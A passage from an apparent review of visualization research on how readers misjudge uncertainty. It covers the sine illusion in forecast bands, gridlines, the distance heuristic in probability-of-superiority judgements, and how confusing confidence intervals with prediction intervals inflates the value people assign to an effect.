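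### Comparing a gentle stretch with a steep one

Knittel, Awuah and colleagues (2024), in *Gridlines Mitigate Sine Illusion in Line Charts*, used a task closer to reading a forecast. They showed people two rising lines, representing two companies' revenues, and asked whether the gap between the lines was larger at Time 1 or Time 2. Both lines were steeper at Time 2. The gap was always 0.1 units at Time 1 and ranged from 0.075 to 0.2 at Time 2, in steps of 0.025. The researchers also used mirror images of the charts, in which the lines fell. Of the 62 people recruited, 31 finished, each judging 1,638 charts.

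People answered correctly 89% of the time when the gap was larger at Time 1, but only 61% of the time when it was larger at Time 2, where the lines were steeper. On plain charts, accuracy fell below 50% once the gap at Time 1 was more than 0.7 times the gap at Time 2. Given the steps in the design, these must be the charts where the gap at Time 2 was 0.125, or 25% larger than the gap at Time 1. Random errors would not bring accuracy below 50%, so on these charts people must have seen the larger gap as the smaller one.

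Another 7,457 trials had equal gaps. These should provide the cleanest test, because the illusion would lead people to choose the gentler stretch more than half the time. They chose Time 1 in 46.6% of these trials. If Time 1 always meant the gentler stretch, this result would count against the illusion. But Time 1 may instead have meant the left-hand position. The steeper stretch would then have come first in the mirrored charts, and averaging the two versions would hide the effect. Separate figures for each version would show whether the illusion occurred.

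Knittel and colleagues compared two models of what people were judging. In the perpendicular model, people start from a point on the lower line and judge the perpendicular distance to the other line. In the equal triangle model, they judge the length of a segment perpendicular to the line that bisects the angle between the two lines, so it meets both lines at the same angle. For each model, the researchers rescored people's answers, treating that model's distance as correct. The answers agreed better with either model than with the true vertical gap, and agreed best with the equal triangle model (p = 0.006).

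The choice between these models matters little for a forecast band of constant width, because its edges are parallel over a short stretch and both models then give the same distance. The models differ when the band's width changes quickly, as it often does when a forecast extends further into the future. Vanderplas and Hofmann's weights suggest a compromise between the vertical and perpendicular widths, which neither model includes. A model with a weight between 0 and 1 might fit the answers better than either.

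People seem to favour perpendicular distances in scatterplots too. Braun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Validation by Eye*, asked some people to fit a line to 100 points by adjusting its slope, and others to judge whether a line was too steep, too flat or about right. Both groups favoured lines steeper than the standard regression line, which minimises the vertical distances to the points. Their answers were more consistent with a line that minimises perpendicular distances. This could reflect a reasonable belief that both quantities contain errors, rather than an illusion. The same habit is harder to justify on a forecast chart, because the dates on its horizontal axis are exact.

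### From apparent width to probability

No one appears to have tested whether people read different probabilities from a forecast band where its curve is steep than where it is level. Vanderplas and Hofmann measured when lines look equal in length, and Knittel and colleagues measured which gap looks larger. Any effect on probability judgements is therefore an inference.

In the epidemic forecast, this bias could lead readers to underestimate the chance of high admissions. The 95% interval extends 100 admissions either way on every date, so the SD is about 51 if the distribution is normal. Twenty days before the peak, when the forecast is 607, the chance of more than 657 admissions is 16%. On the 6 cm chart, a weight of 0.4 makes the band look about 75% as wide as it is. A reader who took that apparent width as real would infer an SD of about 38 and put the chance at 10%. A reader who judged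 entirely by perpendicular width would put it at about 4%.

| Basis for judging the width | Apparent width | Imagined chance of more than 657 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| True vertical width | 100% | 16% |
| Weight of 0.14 | 90% | 14% |
| Weight of 0.4 | 75% | 10% |
| Weight of 0.67 | 65% | 6% |
| Perpendicular width | 55% | 4% |

These figures depend on the reader judging the band's width by eye and then comparing it with a count of admissions given as a number. Readers can avoid the error by tracing the upper edge across to the vertical axis, where it stands at 707. This puts 657 halfway between the forecast and the edge, however steep the curve is. The illusion may also cancel out if the reader judges everything by eye. A dot halfway between the curve and the edge should still look about halfway, because both distances shrink by roughly the same factor.

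The illusion should therefore distort probability judgments most when a reader compares different dates. Someone who uses the way a spread of 200 admissions looks at the peak to judge the spread on the rise will underestimate it. They may then conclude that a hospital needs less spare capacity on the rise than at the peak. An experiment could test this by showing the same interval on both dates and asking readers for the chance that admissions exceed the forecast by 50 on each. Without the illusion, the average answers should be equal.

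### What the remedies cost

Cleveland and McGill recommended plotting the difference between two curves on a separate chart. For the epidemic, a small chart under the forecast could show the width of the interval on each date. If the width were 200 admissions throughout, the reader would see a level line, with no slope to distort it. Vanderplas and Hofmann object that a second chart takes up more space and makes readers combine the two from memory. They also point out that separating the spread from the trend requires a model of the trend, which the illusion may already have influenced. This last objection applies to exploring raw data but not to a forecast, which comes with its own central curve and interval, so only the first two apply here.

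The vertical correction keeps everything on one chart but draws the wrong interval. At the steepest point of the 6 cm chart, the full correction would extend the band from 100 to about 182 admissions either side of the curve. Even a weight of 0.4 would extend it to 133, and for a normal forecast that wider interval would contain the outcome about 99% of the time, although it is labelled 95%. When Vanderplas and Hofmann applied the full correction to petrol prices, some of the corrected prices were negative. They compare their corrections to the columns of the Parthenon, which the builders widened in the middle to look straight from a distance, but a chart also has to give readers accurate values. Vanderplas and Hofmann propose the corrections as a temporary check for analysts, which is a more suitable use than a published forecast.

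The horizontal correction preserves the numbers on the vertical axis but distorts time. The full correction places each date according to the curve's total rise and fall up to then, which makes the slope equally steep everywhere. The five days around the peak of the epidemic would shrink from 4.2% of the horizontal axis to 0.8%, while the 20 days around the steepest part of the rise would grow from 17% to 28%. With a weight of 0.35, the correction would be milder, and those periods would take up 3.0% and 21%. Readers could still look up the admissions for any date, but they would no longer see how long the wave took to rise. Even the full correction wouldn't restore the band's true width. On the 6 cm chart, the slope would be about 0.8 everywhere and the perpendicular width about 77% of the vertical width, so the band would look too narrow by the same proportion throughout.

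Making the chart flatter avoids distorting either axis. At a height of 3 cm, the perpendicular width at the steepest point is 80% of the vertical width, and with a weight of 0.4 the band should look about 91% as wide as it is. But flattening also shrinks everything on the chart, including the band, and thin bands produce a stronger illusion, so it may help less than the formula predicts. It can also conflict with a common recommendation to choose proportions that make typical slopes about 45 degrees, which helps people judge rates of change. At 45 degrees, the perpendicular width is 71% of the vertical width. Vanderplas and Hofmann note that following the recommendation would have strengthened the illusion in their petrol chart.

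Designers of streamgraphs, which stack several quantities as flowing coloured layers, can also move the layers up and down to make them flatter, because only a layer's thickness matters. Bu and colleagues chose the order of the layers and the shape of the lowest edge to reduce the slopes, and demonstrated the method on COVID-19 data, where steep layers had looked thinner than they were. *Assessing the Readability of Stacked Graphs* reports that less distorted layers seem easier to read. A forecast band can't be moved this way, because its vertical position shows the forecast values.

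Gridlines are the simplest addition, and their direction seems to matter. Vanderplas and Hofmann drew horizontal gridlines behind the vertical lines of the sine illusion and remarked that they didn't help, even though they provide a clear basis for comparing lengths. Knittel and colleagues used vertical gridlines and found an improvement. These results are compatible because horizontal gridlines require a reader to read off two heights and subtract one from the other, while a vertical gridline shows which direction to measure, and the part of it inside the band has the correct length. The evidence on horizontal gridlines is also weaker, because the remark came from a demonstration and not an experiment.

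Knittel and colleagues also tested dotted lines, which they hoped would stop people judging by the area around the points. People did worse with dotted lines (correct in 61.2% of trials) than with plain lines (66.5%), but better with vertical gridlines (72.1%). Gridlines worked slightly better when they passed exactly through the two times (73.5%) than when they didn't (70.9%), so most of the benefit didn't depend on having a line at exactly those times.

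But the overall score favours any design that makes people choose Time 2 more often, because the gap was larger at Time 2 in four of the five unequal steps. When the gap was larger at Time 1, gridlines made people less accurate. The odds of a correct answer were 2.75 times as high with plain lines as with gridlines, and 4.18 times as high with dotted lines. (The paper describes these figures as ratios of accuracy, but accuracy averaging 89% can't vary that much.) If each step had about the same number of trials, the published figures imply roughly these results.

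| Design | Correct overall | Correct when the gap was larger at Time 1 (estimate) | Correct when the gap was larger at Time 2 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lines | 66.5% | 92% | 60% |
| Dotted lines | 61.2% | 94% | 53% |
| Vertical gridlines | 72.1% | 80% | 70% |

Gridlines brought the two success rates closer together, as a weaker illusion would. Knittel and colleagues suspect that gridlines made people second-guess themselves when the gap was larger at Time 1. A simpler explanation is that the illusion had been biasing people toward the right answer on those charts, and gridlines weakened it. If the two kinds of chart had been equally common, people would have scored about 76% with plain lines and 75% with gridlines, so gridlines seem to have reduced the bias without making people better at comparing the gaps.

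Braun and colleagues added vertical lines between the points and the trend line in scatterplots, and people became less biased towards steep lines. But their judgements didn't become as accurate as the researchers had hoped, and they found the task harder. Adding a 95% confidence band didn't bring the hoped-for improvement in accuracy either. However, Reimann, Ram and Gaschler (2023) found in *Lollipops Help Align Visual and Statistical Fit Estimates in Scatterplots* that vertical lines helped people judge how well a curved trend fitted the points where it was steep.

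Reducing the bias can still be worthwhile if uncertainty tends to be greatest on the slopes, as it is when forecasters are unsure about the timing of a wave. The number of vertical lines probably matters, because the original sine illusion consists entirely of vertical lines, which look unequal even though they are the same length. Vanderplas and Hofmann found that the illusion disappears when a reader considers only two of the lines. On the epidemic chart, a designer could add one error bar at the peak and another on the rise, so that readers have two vertical lengths to compare and the band still shows the dates in between.

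## Judging a difference by the distance between two points

Suppose a chart plots the average test scores of two classes, 50 for the first and 60 for the second. The distance between the two points shows that the averages differ by 10, but it doesn't show how likely a pupil from the second class is to outscore a pupil from the first. That also depends on how much scores vary within each class. A reader who uses the distance heuristic judges this likelihood from the distance and largely ignores the variation.

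### From a gap and a spread to a probability

The probability of superiority is the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from another. To calculate it for the two classes, pick one pupil at random from each and subtract the first class's score from the second's. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same SD, σ, this difference follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10. Its SD is √(σ² + σ²) = σ√2, because both pupils' scores vary. The pupil from the second class wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

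probability of superiority = Φ(gap / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below any value.

| SD in each class | Probability of superiority with a gap of 10 | Gap needed for a probability of 76% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 5 |
| 10 | 76% | 10 |
| 15 | 68% | 15 |

A gap of 10 between the two points takes up the same distance on the page whatever the SD, but the odds in favour of the second pupil fall from about 12 to 1 when the SD is 5 to about 2 to 1 when it is 15. Stretching the axis would change the distance on the page but not the odds.

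The formula also assumes that the two values are unrelated. In one chart from Hullman and colleagues' experiment on hypothetical outcome plots, the average amount of one chemical in seawater was 5 higher than that of another, and each had an SD of 15, for which the formula gives 59%. But vials with a lot of one chemical also tended to have a lot of the other (a correlation of 0.95), so the chemical with the higher average exceeded the other in 85% of vials. Ordinary error bars don't show this correlation, so someone who read them correctly and applied the formula would still have got the answer wrong.

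People made much larger errors than that on simpler charts. In one, the averages were 50 and 60 and the SDs were 10, so the correct answer was 76%. More than half of the 96 people who saw error bars gave answers about 50 percentage points too low, mostly 20% or 25%. The question was about the chemical with the higher average, so the answer had to be above 50%. Hullman and colleagues suggest that some people answered an easier question, such as how far apart the averages were. The second average was 20% higher than the first, so some may have reported that percentage. However, the researchers found no obvious pattern in the errors, and many people may have been guessing. An experiment that tests for the distance heuristic needs charts in which the gap and the spread vary separately.

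### A test with fantasy sports teams

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants managed an imaginary sports team. They saw charts of the team's predicted score with and without a new player. For each chart, they estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player (the probability of superiority), then decided whether to pay for the player.

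The team needed 100 points to win an award. Its average score without the player was 100, so it had a 50% chance of winning without him. The award was worth $3.17 million in play money, and the player cost $1 million. If p is the chance of winning with the player, paying earns (3.17p − 1) million on average, and not paying earns 3.17 × 0.5 = 1.585 million. These are equal when p is about 81.5%, which happens when the average score with the player is 0.9 SDs above 100. That corresponds to a probability of superiority of Φ(0.9/√2), or 74%, so the best policy was to pay whenever the probability of superiority was above 74%.

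The researchers assigned each person to one of four formats: 95% intervals, density plots, quantile dotplots with 20 dots, or hypothetical outcome plots that showed 2.5 frames a second. Everyone judged 16 charts with a vertical line at each mean and 16 without, so the study tested eight designs. Half saw the charts with marked means first.

Each set of 16 charts combined eight probabilities of superiority, from 55% to 95%, with two levels of spread. The SD of the difference between the two predicted scores was 5 or 15 points, so each prediction had an SD of about 3.5 or 10.6. All the charts used the same axis, so a large improvement could look small when the spread was small. At a 95% probability of superiority, the means were 8.2 points apart with the smaller spread and 24.7 with the larger one.

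After each decision, participants learned whether their team had won a simulated game. They received $1 for taking part, plus 8 cents for every million above 150 million in their final account, but nothing extra for accurate estimates. Kale and colleagues recruited 879 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 622. Most of those excluded had failed at least one of two attention checks.

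They analysed the estimates in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because earlier research suggests that people perceive probabilities on roughly that scale. Their model was a straight line:

log odds of the estimate = intercept + slope × log odds of the truth.

A slope of 1 would mean no bias. The intercept was close to 50%, so a slope below 1 meant that people's estimates were too close to 50%. The slope could vary with the format, the spread, whether the means were marked, and the order of the two sets. The model also allowed for practice and differences between people. For the decisions, the researchers used logistic regression, which models a yes-or-no choice, to find the chance of winning at which a participant would pay half the time. They could compare this with the best cut-off, 81.5%.

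### How large the errors were

Participants underestimated the probability of superiority with every format. The table shows their average error when the means were not marked, and how their decisions compared with the best policy.

| Format | Average underestimate | Decisions at the smaller spread | Decisions at the larger spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile dotplots | 8.6 points | Paid too readily, but about right with marked means | Paid too readily |
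| Density plots | 12.4 points | About right, but slightly worse with marked means | Paid too readily, though less so than with most designs |
| Hypothetical outcome plots | 14.0 points | Too cautious, and more so with marked means | Paid too readily |
| Intervals | 14.8 points | Too cautious, and more so with marked means | Paid too readily, though less so than with most designs unless the means were marked |

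By a rough calculation, these errors imply a slope of about 0.57 for dotplots and 0.34 for intervals. At those slopes, a reader would estimate a true 95% as 84% from a dotplot and 73% from an interval.

Underestimation by itself is weak evidence for the distance heuristic, because people who are unsure of a probability often choose a value near the middle of the scale. But the heuristic also predicts how marking the means should affect estimates. If the marks draw attention to the gap between the means, they should lower estimates at the smaller spread, where the gap looks small even for a large improvement. At the larger spread, they should lower estimates less, or even raise them.

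The results mostly fit this prediction, but the effects were tiny. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Reasoning with Uncertainty Visualizations*, Kale (2022) reports that marking the means at the smaller spread lowered the slope by an average of 0.031 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.044), which increased the average error by only 0.8 percentage points. At the larger spread, the marks reduced the error by about 1.5 points for intervals and 1.0 for density plots, but increased it by 0.3 for hypothetical outcome plots. Kale and colleagues suspect that the marks had little effect because people already compared the distributions' positions without them.

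The decisions are better evidence of how much people neglected spread. Averaged over the formats without marked means, people paid half the time when the chance of winning was 0.6 percentage points above the best cut-off at the smaller spread, and 9.5 points below it at the larger spread. The next table converts these chances into gaps between the two means.

| Reader | Gap at which the reader pays half the time, smaller spread | Gap at which the reader pays half the time, larger spread | Ratio |
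|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 3.2 points | 9.5 points | 3.0 |
| Average participant, means not marked | 3.3 points | 6.2 points | 1.9 |
| Average participant, means marked | 3.5 points | 5.5 points | 1.6 |
| Distance alone | Any fixed gap | The same gap | 1.0 |

The average participant therefore required a larger gap when the spread was larger, but did not increase it enough. When the means were marked, people behaved a little more as if only the distance mattered. A taste for gambling can't explain this pattern, because it would have made people pay too readily at both levels of spread. But the ratio of 1.9 is an average, and could come from a mixture of people who ignored the spread and people who fully allowed for it.

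### Why the best estimates didn't lead to the best decisions

Dotplots gave the most accurate estimates, but density plots without marked means gave the most consistently good decisions. The two can differ because a biased estimate doesn't have to lead to a bad decision. Suppose paying for a player is worthwhile only above 74%, and a reader whose estimates are always too low sees 74% as 59%. If the reader pays for every player who seems better than 59%, all of the decisions will be correct. Participants could have learned such a cut-off from the simulated games, although a single win or loss is weak evidence of whether a decision was sound. A reader with perfect estimates may still decide badly, for example by paying at 65% because they enjoy gambling.

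Wu and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by scoring people's estimates as if they were decisions. A participant who ignored the charts and always made the same choice would earn an average of about 1.57 million per decision, while one who used the charts perfectly would earn 1.77 million. People's actual decisions came fairly close to the higher figure, but the decisions implied by their estimates scored closer to the lower one. The estimates scored considerably better when Wu and colleagues recalibrated them by looking up what had usually been true when people gave each answer. People had evidently learned a lot from the charts but had trouble expressing it as a probability of superiority.

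Kale and colleagues had suggested that people use different heuristics to estimate a probability and to act on it, or that they took less care over the estimates because only the decisions affected their pay. Wu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the two tasks required different numbers. People estimated the probability of superiority, but their decisions depended on the chance of winning (scoring at least 100 with the player), which is easier to read from the charts. At the best cut-off, the chance of winning is about 82% and the probability of superiority is 74%. If people had estimated the chance of winning instead, the best charts for estimates and decisions might have matched more closely.

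A designer who wants to support a particular decision should therefore test charts with that decision, because the chart that gives the most accurate estimates may not lead to the best decisions. But a chart that works well in one test may not work when the costs change. If the player's price halved, paying would be worthwhile once the chance of winning passed about 66%. A reader who had learned to pay above 59% would have to learn a new cut-off, while a reader with accurate estimates could calculate it. Accurate estimates therefore matter more for a public forecast, whose readers face many different costs.

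### How participants read the charts

After each set of charts, participants described how they had used them. Kale and colleagues classified the answers of the 442 people who gave enough detail. Some described more than one method.

| Method | People who described it | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 275 of 442 (62%) | Ranks differences correctly if the spread and the axis stay the same |
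| Chance of reaching 100 points | 160 of 442 (36%) | Correct for the decision, but too high as an estimate of the probability of superiority |
| Distance relative to spread | 35 of 442 (8%) | Ranks differences correctly at any spread |
| Overlap of the distributions | 31 of 442 (7%) | Ranks differences correctly at any spread, if both distributions are equally wide |
| Counting frames in which the order changed | 19 of 121 who saw the animation (16%) | Correct for the estimate, given enough frames |
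| Switching between methods | 129 of 442 (29%) | Depends on the methods |

Distance alone could mislead participants because the study mixed two levels of spread. A player who put the team 8.2 points ahead had a probability of superiority of 95% at the smaller spread but only 71% at the larger one, so participants should have paid in the first case and not in the second. The share of people who relied on distance was only slightly lower with dotplots (58%) than with intervals (65%), although dotplots show much more of the distribution. The researchers counted people as relying on distance if they described distance and didn't mention spread, so these figures may include some who took account of spread without saying so.

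People who compare distance with spread can decide well with a simple rule. A 95% interval is 3.92 SDs long, so the best cut-off, 0.9 SDs, is about 23% of its length. A participant who saw intervals could have paid whenever the gap between the two midpoints exceeded about a quarter of one interval's length. Kale and colleagues expect people who make this comparison by eye to still underestimate the difference, though less than people who use distance alone.

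Overlap also depends on the ratio of the gap to the spread. Two normal distributions with the same SD (σ) share an area of 2Φ(−gap / 2σ). At the best cut-off, the shared area is 65% and the probability of superiority is 74%. A reader who treated the shared area as a 50/50 chance would estimate that probability as 100 − 65/2 ≈ 67%. A reader who waits for the overlap to disappear is much too cautious, because two 95% intervals separate completely only when the gap is 3.92 SDs and the probability of superiority is 99.7%.

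One participant combined two rules, always paying if the distribution with the player was entirely beyond the line for the winning score, and otherwise considering how much the two distributions overlapped. A 95% interval is entirely beyond the line when the chance of winning reaches 97.5%. Paying was right at any chance above 81.5%, so the first rule was correct whenever it applied, but between 81.5% and 97.5% the participant had only the vaguer rule about overlap.

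The chance of winning was easiest to find on a dotplot, where participants could count the dots beyond 100 points. At the best cut-off, about 16 of the 20 dots are beyond 100. Someone who read the chance of winning accurately and gave it as the probability of superiority would answer 82% when the correct answer was 74%, or 99% when it was 95%. These are overestimates, whereas Kale and colleagues expected the method to produce mild underestimates.

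This error may have offset some of the general underestimation with dotplots, since 42% of the people who saw them described the method. But it can't fully explain the dotplots' advantage, because 41% of the people who saw the animation also described the method, and their estimates were much less accurate.

With the animation, viewers could estimate the probability of superiority directly by counting the frames in which the score with the player was higher. If it was higher in 6 of 8 frames, the estimate would be 75%. Watching longer allows a more precise estimate, because 8 frames give steps of 12.5 percentage points, while the full loop of 20 gives steps of 5. Dotplots offer no such shortcut, since a reader would have to compare each of the 20 dots in one distribution with each of the 20 in the other, or 400 pairs.

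Switching was most common with the animation (40%) and least common with dotplots (21%). When marked means appeared halfway through, 31% of people changed their method, compared with only 10% when the marks disappeared. Of the 67 people who had started with marked means and relied on them, 44 still tried to estimate the means by eye after the marks disappeared. Switching from judging distance to judging the chance of winning should improve a person's decisions, while switching from overlap to distance should make them worse. The average effect of marked means could therefore be small even if they affected some people quite strongly.

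### Is the heuristic perceptual or a deliberate shortcut?

A reader might rely on distance for at least three reasons. The distance may be so much easier to see than the spread that it distorts the reader's impression of the difference, even when the reader is trying to use both. The reader may understand the spread but ignore it to save effort. Or the reader may not know that spread matters. A clearer drawing should help most in the first case, a stronger incentive in the second, and an explanation in the third.

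People neglect spread even when they read lists of numbers instead of a graph. Trumpower, Hachey and Mewaldt (2009), in *Persistence of Naïve Statistical Reasoning Concerning Analysis of Variance*, gave 57 students lists of how far three normal and three frozen golf balls had travelled. The students, who had recently finished an introductory statistics course, rated how strongly each list supported the claim that frozen balls go farther. They rated a gap of 100 yards with an SD of 50 as stronger evidence than a gap of 4 yards with an SD of 1. The smaller gap is the more reliable difference, because it is four times its SD and the larger gap is only twice its SD. Listing the numbers in one column instead of two did not change the result.

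A purely visual explanation can't account for this result. The students may have thought that 4 yards was too small to matter, which is reasonable in golf but doesn't answer the question. With a 4-yard gap, they also rated the evidence as stronger when the SD was 50 than when it was 1, although a larger SD makes the evidence weaker, so they weren't simply ignoring the spread.

Kramer, Telfer and Towler (2017), in *Visual Comparison of Two Data Sets*, showed each of 165 people one of seven charts that plotted every value as a dot. They told people that 20 children had drunk water before a memory test and 20 others had drunk a product called Brain Juice, then asked them to rate the size of the improvement from 0 to 9. By coincidence, the charts allow a comparison of two ways of reaching the same probability of superiority.

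| Probability of superiority | Average rating when the gap varied (SD 10) | Average rating when the SD varied (gap 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 3.21 (gap 5) | 3.67 (SD 20) |
| 76% | 3.83 (gap 10) | 3.83 (SD 10) |
| 92% | 5.29 (gap 20) | 3.96 (SD 5) |
| 99.8% | 6.17 (gap 40) | 4.35 (SD 2.5) |

Widening the gap raised the ratings by about 3 points, while narrowing the spread raised them by only 0.7. Kramer and colleagues found that the gap predicted the ratings and that adding the SD didn't reliably improve the prediction. With about 24 people per chart, however, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.7-point rise runs from about −0.3 to 1.7, so spread may have had some influence. The question is also a problem, because someone asked how large an improvement was can reasonably answer with the difference between the averages, which doesn't depend on the spread.

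In their second experiment, 33 students each rated 16 charts, which combined four gaps with four SDs. This time both the gap and the spread affected the ratings in the right direction. The students could evidently see the spread and knew it mattered, at least when they had other charts to compare it with. This counts against a purely perceptual explanation. But the second group also differed from the first in age and education, and saw the charts on a screen instead of on paper, which may have contributed to the different result.

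The spread also changed from chart to chart in the fantasy sports experiment, and participants' decisions partly allowed for it. Only 8% described comparing distance with spread, but the 36% who judged the chance of winning were also using the spread, since it determines how much of the distribution lies beyond 100 points.

Marking the means with lines provides another test of the perceptual explanation. If people rely on distance because the two points are prominent, making the points more prominent should have a large effect. The lines stood out most in the animation, which otherwise never shows the mean, but even there they had a negligible effect on the average estimate.

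Kale distinguishes heuristics, which people can use deliberately, from ensemble processing, in which the visual system automatically summarises many items at once. Some evidence suggests that this process picks up variation as well as averages. If so, people may have information about the spread and neglect it only when they decide what to base their answer on. Kale regards this as satisficing, or settling for a method that works well enough.

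The small rewards in the fantasy sports experiment fit that explanation, since a better method may not have seemed worth the trouble. By Wu and colleagues' figures, perfect use of the charts would have earned a participant only about 51 cents more over 32 decisions than making the same choice every time. At the larger spread, paying for a player who raised the chance of winning to 72% lost an average of 0.3 million in play money, or 2.4 cents. But nobody has shown that larger rewards would change the method people choose. Kale and colleagues varied the payoffs in pilot studies and found little difference in how well each format supported decisions, and they note that online workers may not respond to changes of this size.

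It is also unclear how much ignorance of statistics contributes. Trumpower and colleagues tested 13 graduate students before and after a three-month statistics course and found no reliable change in their ratings. With so few students, the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement, and a course in statistical tests may not teach people to compare a gap with a spread by eye.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving some people a short lesson in comparing the gap with the length of an interval, some a much larger bonus for accuracy, some both and some neither. If the bonus reduced the error without the lesson, people must have known a better method and avoided the effort. If only the lesson reduced it, they probably lacked the knowledge. If people who had learned the method and been offered the larger bonus still made the error with charts, but not with the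 same values given as numbers, the cause would be perceptual.

Such an experiment would need charts for which the methods give different answers. In a pilot study, Kale and colleagues could not work out from people's answers how many were using each method, because several methods predicted similar answers. Charts with the same gap but different spreads would separate judging by distance alone from the other methods. To separate overlap from the probability of superiority, the two distributions in a chart would also need different SDs. If both have a mean of 50 but one is much wider, they overlap only partly, yet a value from either is equally likely to be the higher one.

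## How the type of interval and the axis range change the judged difference

Comparing the gap between two means with the length of their error bars is a good way to judge the size of a difference only if the bars show how much individual outcomes vary. In many published charts, the bars show how precisely the study estimated each mean, and these can be far shorter. A reader who carefully compares the gap with these bars will overestimate the difference, perhaps by more than a reader who saw no error bars.

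### One difference with short and long error bars

In a hypothetical trial of a memory drug, 400 people take the drug and 400 don't. The treated group averages 105 on a test and the untreated group 100, with a standard deviation of 15 in each. The standard error of each mean is 15 / √400 = 0.75, so the 95% confidence intervals run from 98.5 to 101.5 and from 103.5 to 106.5, with a gap between them. The 95% prediction intervals for one person's score run from about 71 to 129 and from about 76 to 134, and they overlap for about 91% of their length. A random treated person outscores a random untreated person only about 59% of the time (the probability of superiority, Φ(5 / (15√2))).

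A health service buying the drug for thousands of people mainly needs the confidence intervals, but someone deciding whether to take it also needs to know how much scores vary.

A reader who mistakes the confidence interval for the spread of scores will think the SD is 0.75 instead of 15. This error gets worse as the study gets larger, because the SE shrinks.

| People in each group | 95% confidence intervals | Correct probability of superiority | Probability if the reader takes the intervals for the spread of scores |
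|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.1 to 105.9 and 99.1 to 110.9 | 59% | 88% |
| 100 | 97.1 to 102.9 and 102.1 to 107.9 | 59% | 99% |
| 400 | 98.5 to 101.5 and 103.5 to 106.5 | 59% | Over 99.99% |

Readers can't rely on a convention to know which interval a chart shows. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, where 49% of the error bars showed standard errors and 42% standard deviations.

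### How much people would pay for a better boulder

Hofman and colleagues tested the confusion with an imaginary sport. They asked 2,400 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to picture themselves sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent. The longer slide won 250 "Ice Dollars". The opponent used a standard boulder, which slid 100 metres on average. Participants could rent a special one that averaged 104 metres. The SD was 15.3 metres for both, so the special boulder would win 57% of the time.

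Some people saw 95% confidence intervals based on 1,000 slides of each boulder (99 to 101 metres and 103 to 105). Others saw 95% prediction intervals (70 to 130 and 74 to 134). A caption explained the interval in terms of future slides. The researchers asked how much people would pay for the special boulder and how often they expected to win with it. The sample was 1,743 people, after the researchers excluded about a quarter of participants for failing to answer that two standard boulders would each win half the time.

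People who saw confidence intervals thought they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder and were willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals thought they would win 67% of the time and were willing to pay 50. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, the boulder is worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5. Most of the overpayment seems to come from misjudging the odds, since a boulder that won 86% of the time would be worth 90 and one that won 67% of the time would be worth 42.5, roughly what each group offered.

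The average could be 86% even if only some people confused the intervals. If some were certain they would win and the rest answered 67%, like the group with prediction intervals, about 58% would have to be certain. This estimate is rough, but in the second experiment the most common answer with confidence intervals was indeed close to 100%.

For half of the participants, the caption described both types of interval, whichever one the chart showed. With this caption, the difference in willingness to pay was 18 Ice Dollars (72 against 54) instead of 30, so having all the information in words reduced the mistake but didn't prevent it.

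### Separating the interval from the axis

The charts in the first experiment also had different vertical axes. The axis for the confidence intervals covered about 6 metres, so the 4-metre gap filled two-thirds of its height. The axis for the prediction intervals covered about 60 metres, so the gap filled one-fifteenth. In their second experiment, Hofman and colleagues therefore added a chart with confidence intervals on the wide axis. They also added a hypothetical outcome plot that showed one slide of each boulder per frame, at 2.5 frames a second. The analysis covered 1,830 people.

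| Display | Average willingness to pay (Ice Dollars) |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, narrow axis | 88 |
| Confidence intervals, wide axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals, wide axis | 52 |
| Hypothetical outcome plot, wide axis | 49 |
| Value to someone who cares only about the average payoff | 17.5 |

Widening the axis lowered the average offer by 18, and changing the type of interval lowered it by another 18. Widening the axis changed the estimated chance of winning only slightly, while changing the type of interval had a much larger effect. A designer who keeps the confidence intervals and widens the axis may therefore make a treatment look less valuable without correcting readers' estimates of the chance of winning.

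Participants also reconstructed the distribution of outcomes from memory by placing 100 balls for each boulder into 20 distance ranges. On average, they got the means about right with every display. For the small effect, the correct SD was 15.3 metres, but the SD of their balls averaged about 17.5 with prediction intervals or the animation and about 11 with confidence intervals. An SD of 11 would imply only a 60% chance of winning, far below what people shown confidence intervals believed, so the average probably mixes people who imagined hardly any variation with others who imagined a lot.

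Half of the participants saw a larger effect, with a special boulder that averaged 116 metres and won 76% of the time. The correct answer was 19 percentage points higher than for the small effect, but estimates rose by only 3 points with confidence intervals on the narrow axis, partly because many estimates were already close to 100%. With prediction intervals or the animation, estimates rose by 10 points and came close to the correct answer. Some of that accuracy may be luck, because a person who knows only that the special boulder is better might guess 75%, halfway between 50% and 100%.

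Prediction intervals and the animation worked about equally well, although the animation had done much better than error bars in the earlier experiment with vials of seawater. Hofman and colleagues suspect the order of their questions explains this. They first asked about two standard boulders, where the answer was 50%, which may have made it obvious that the special boulder's chance had to be higher. Unlike in the seawater experiment, few people answered below 50%.

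### Adding the missing information in words

*Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) reports four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, using the same game and the 57% boulder. In the first, 750 people learned about the special boulder in one of five ways, including a sentence saying that it slid 4 metres further on average. Every group overestimated the boulder's chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points. Estimates were highest, at around 90%, among people who saw a chart of means and confidence intervals, even though they also had a written explanation of what a 95% confidence interval is. People who were told only the average difference of 4 metres gave more accurate estimates.

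In the second experiment, 1,800 people answered after seeing that chart, and most then read an extra sentence before revising their answers. Telling them to expect the special boulder to win 57 times in 100 reduced the error in their willingness to pay by 53% on average. Two other sentences did not do reliably worse. One gave the range that would contain about 95% of slides. The other said that the boulder would win about as often as, among American women, a random 16-year-old is taller than a random 15-year-old. Saying only that the difference was small relative to the variation between slides helped less.

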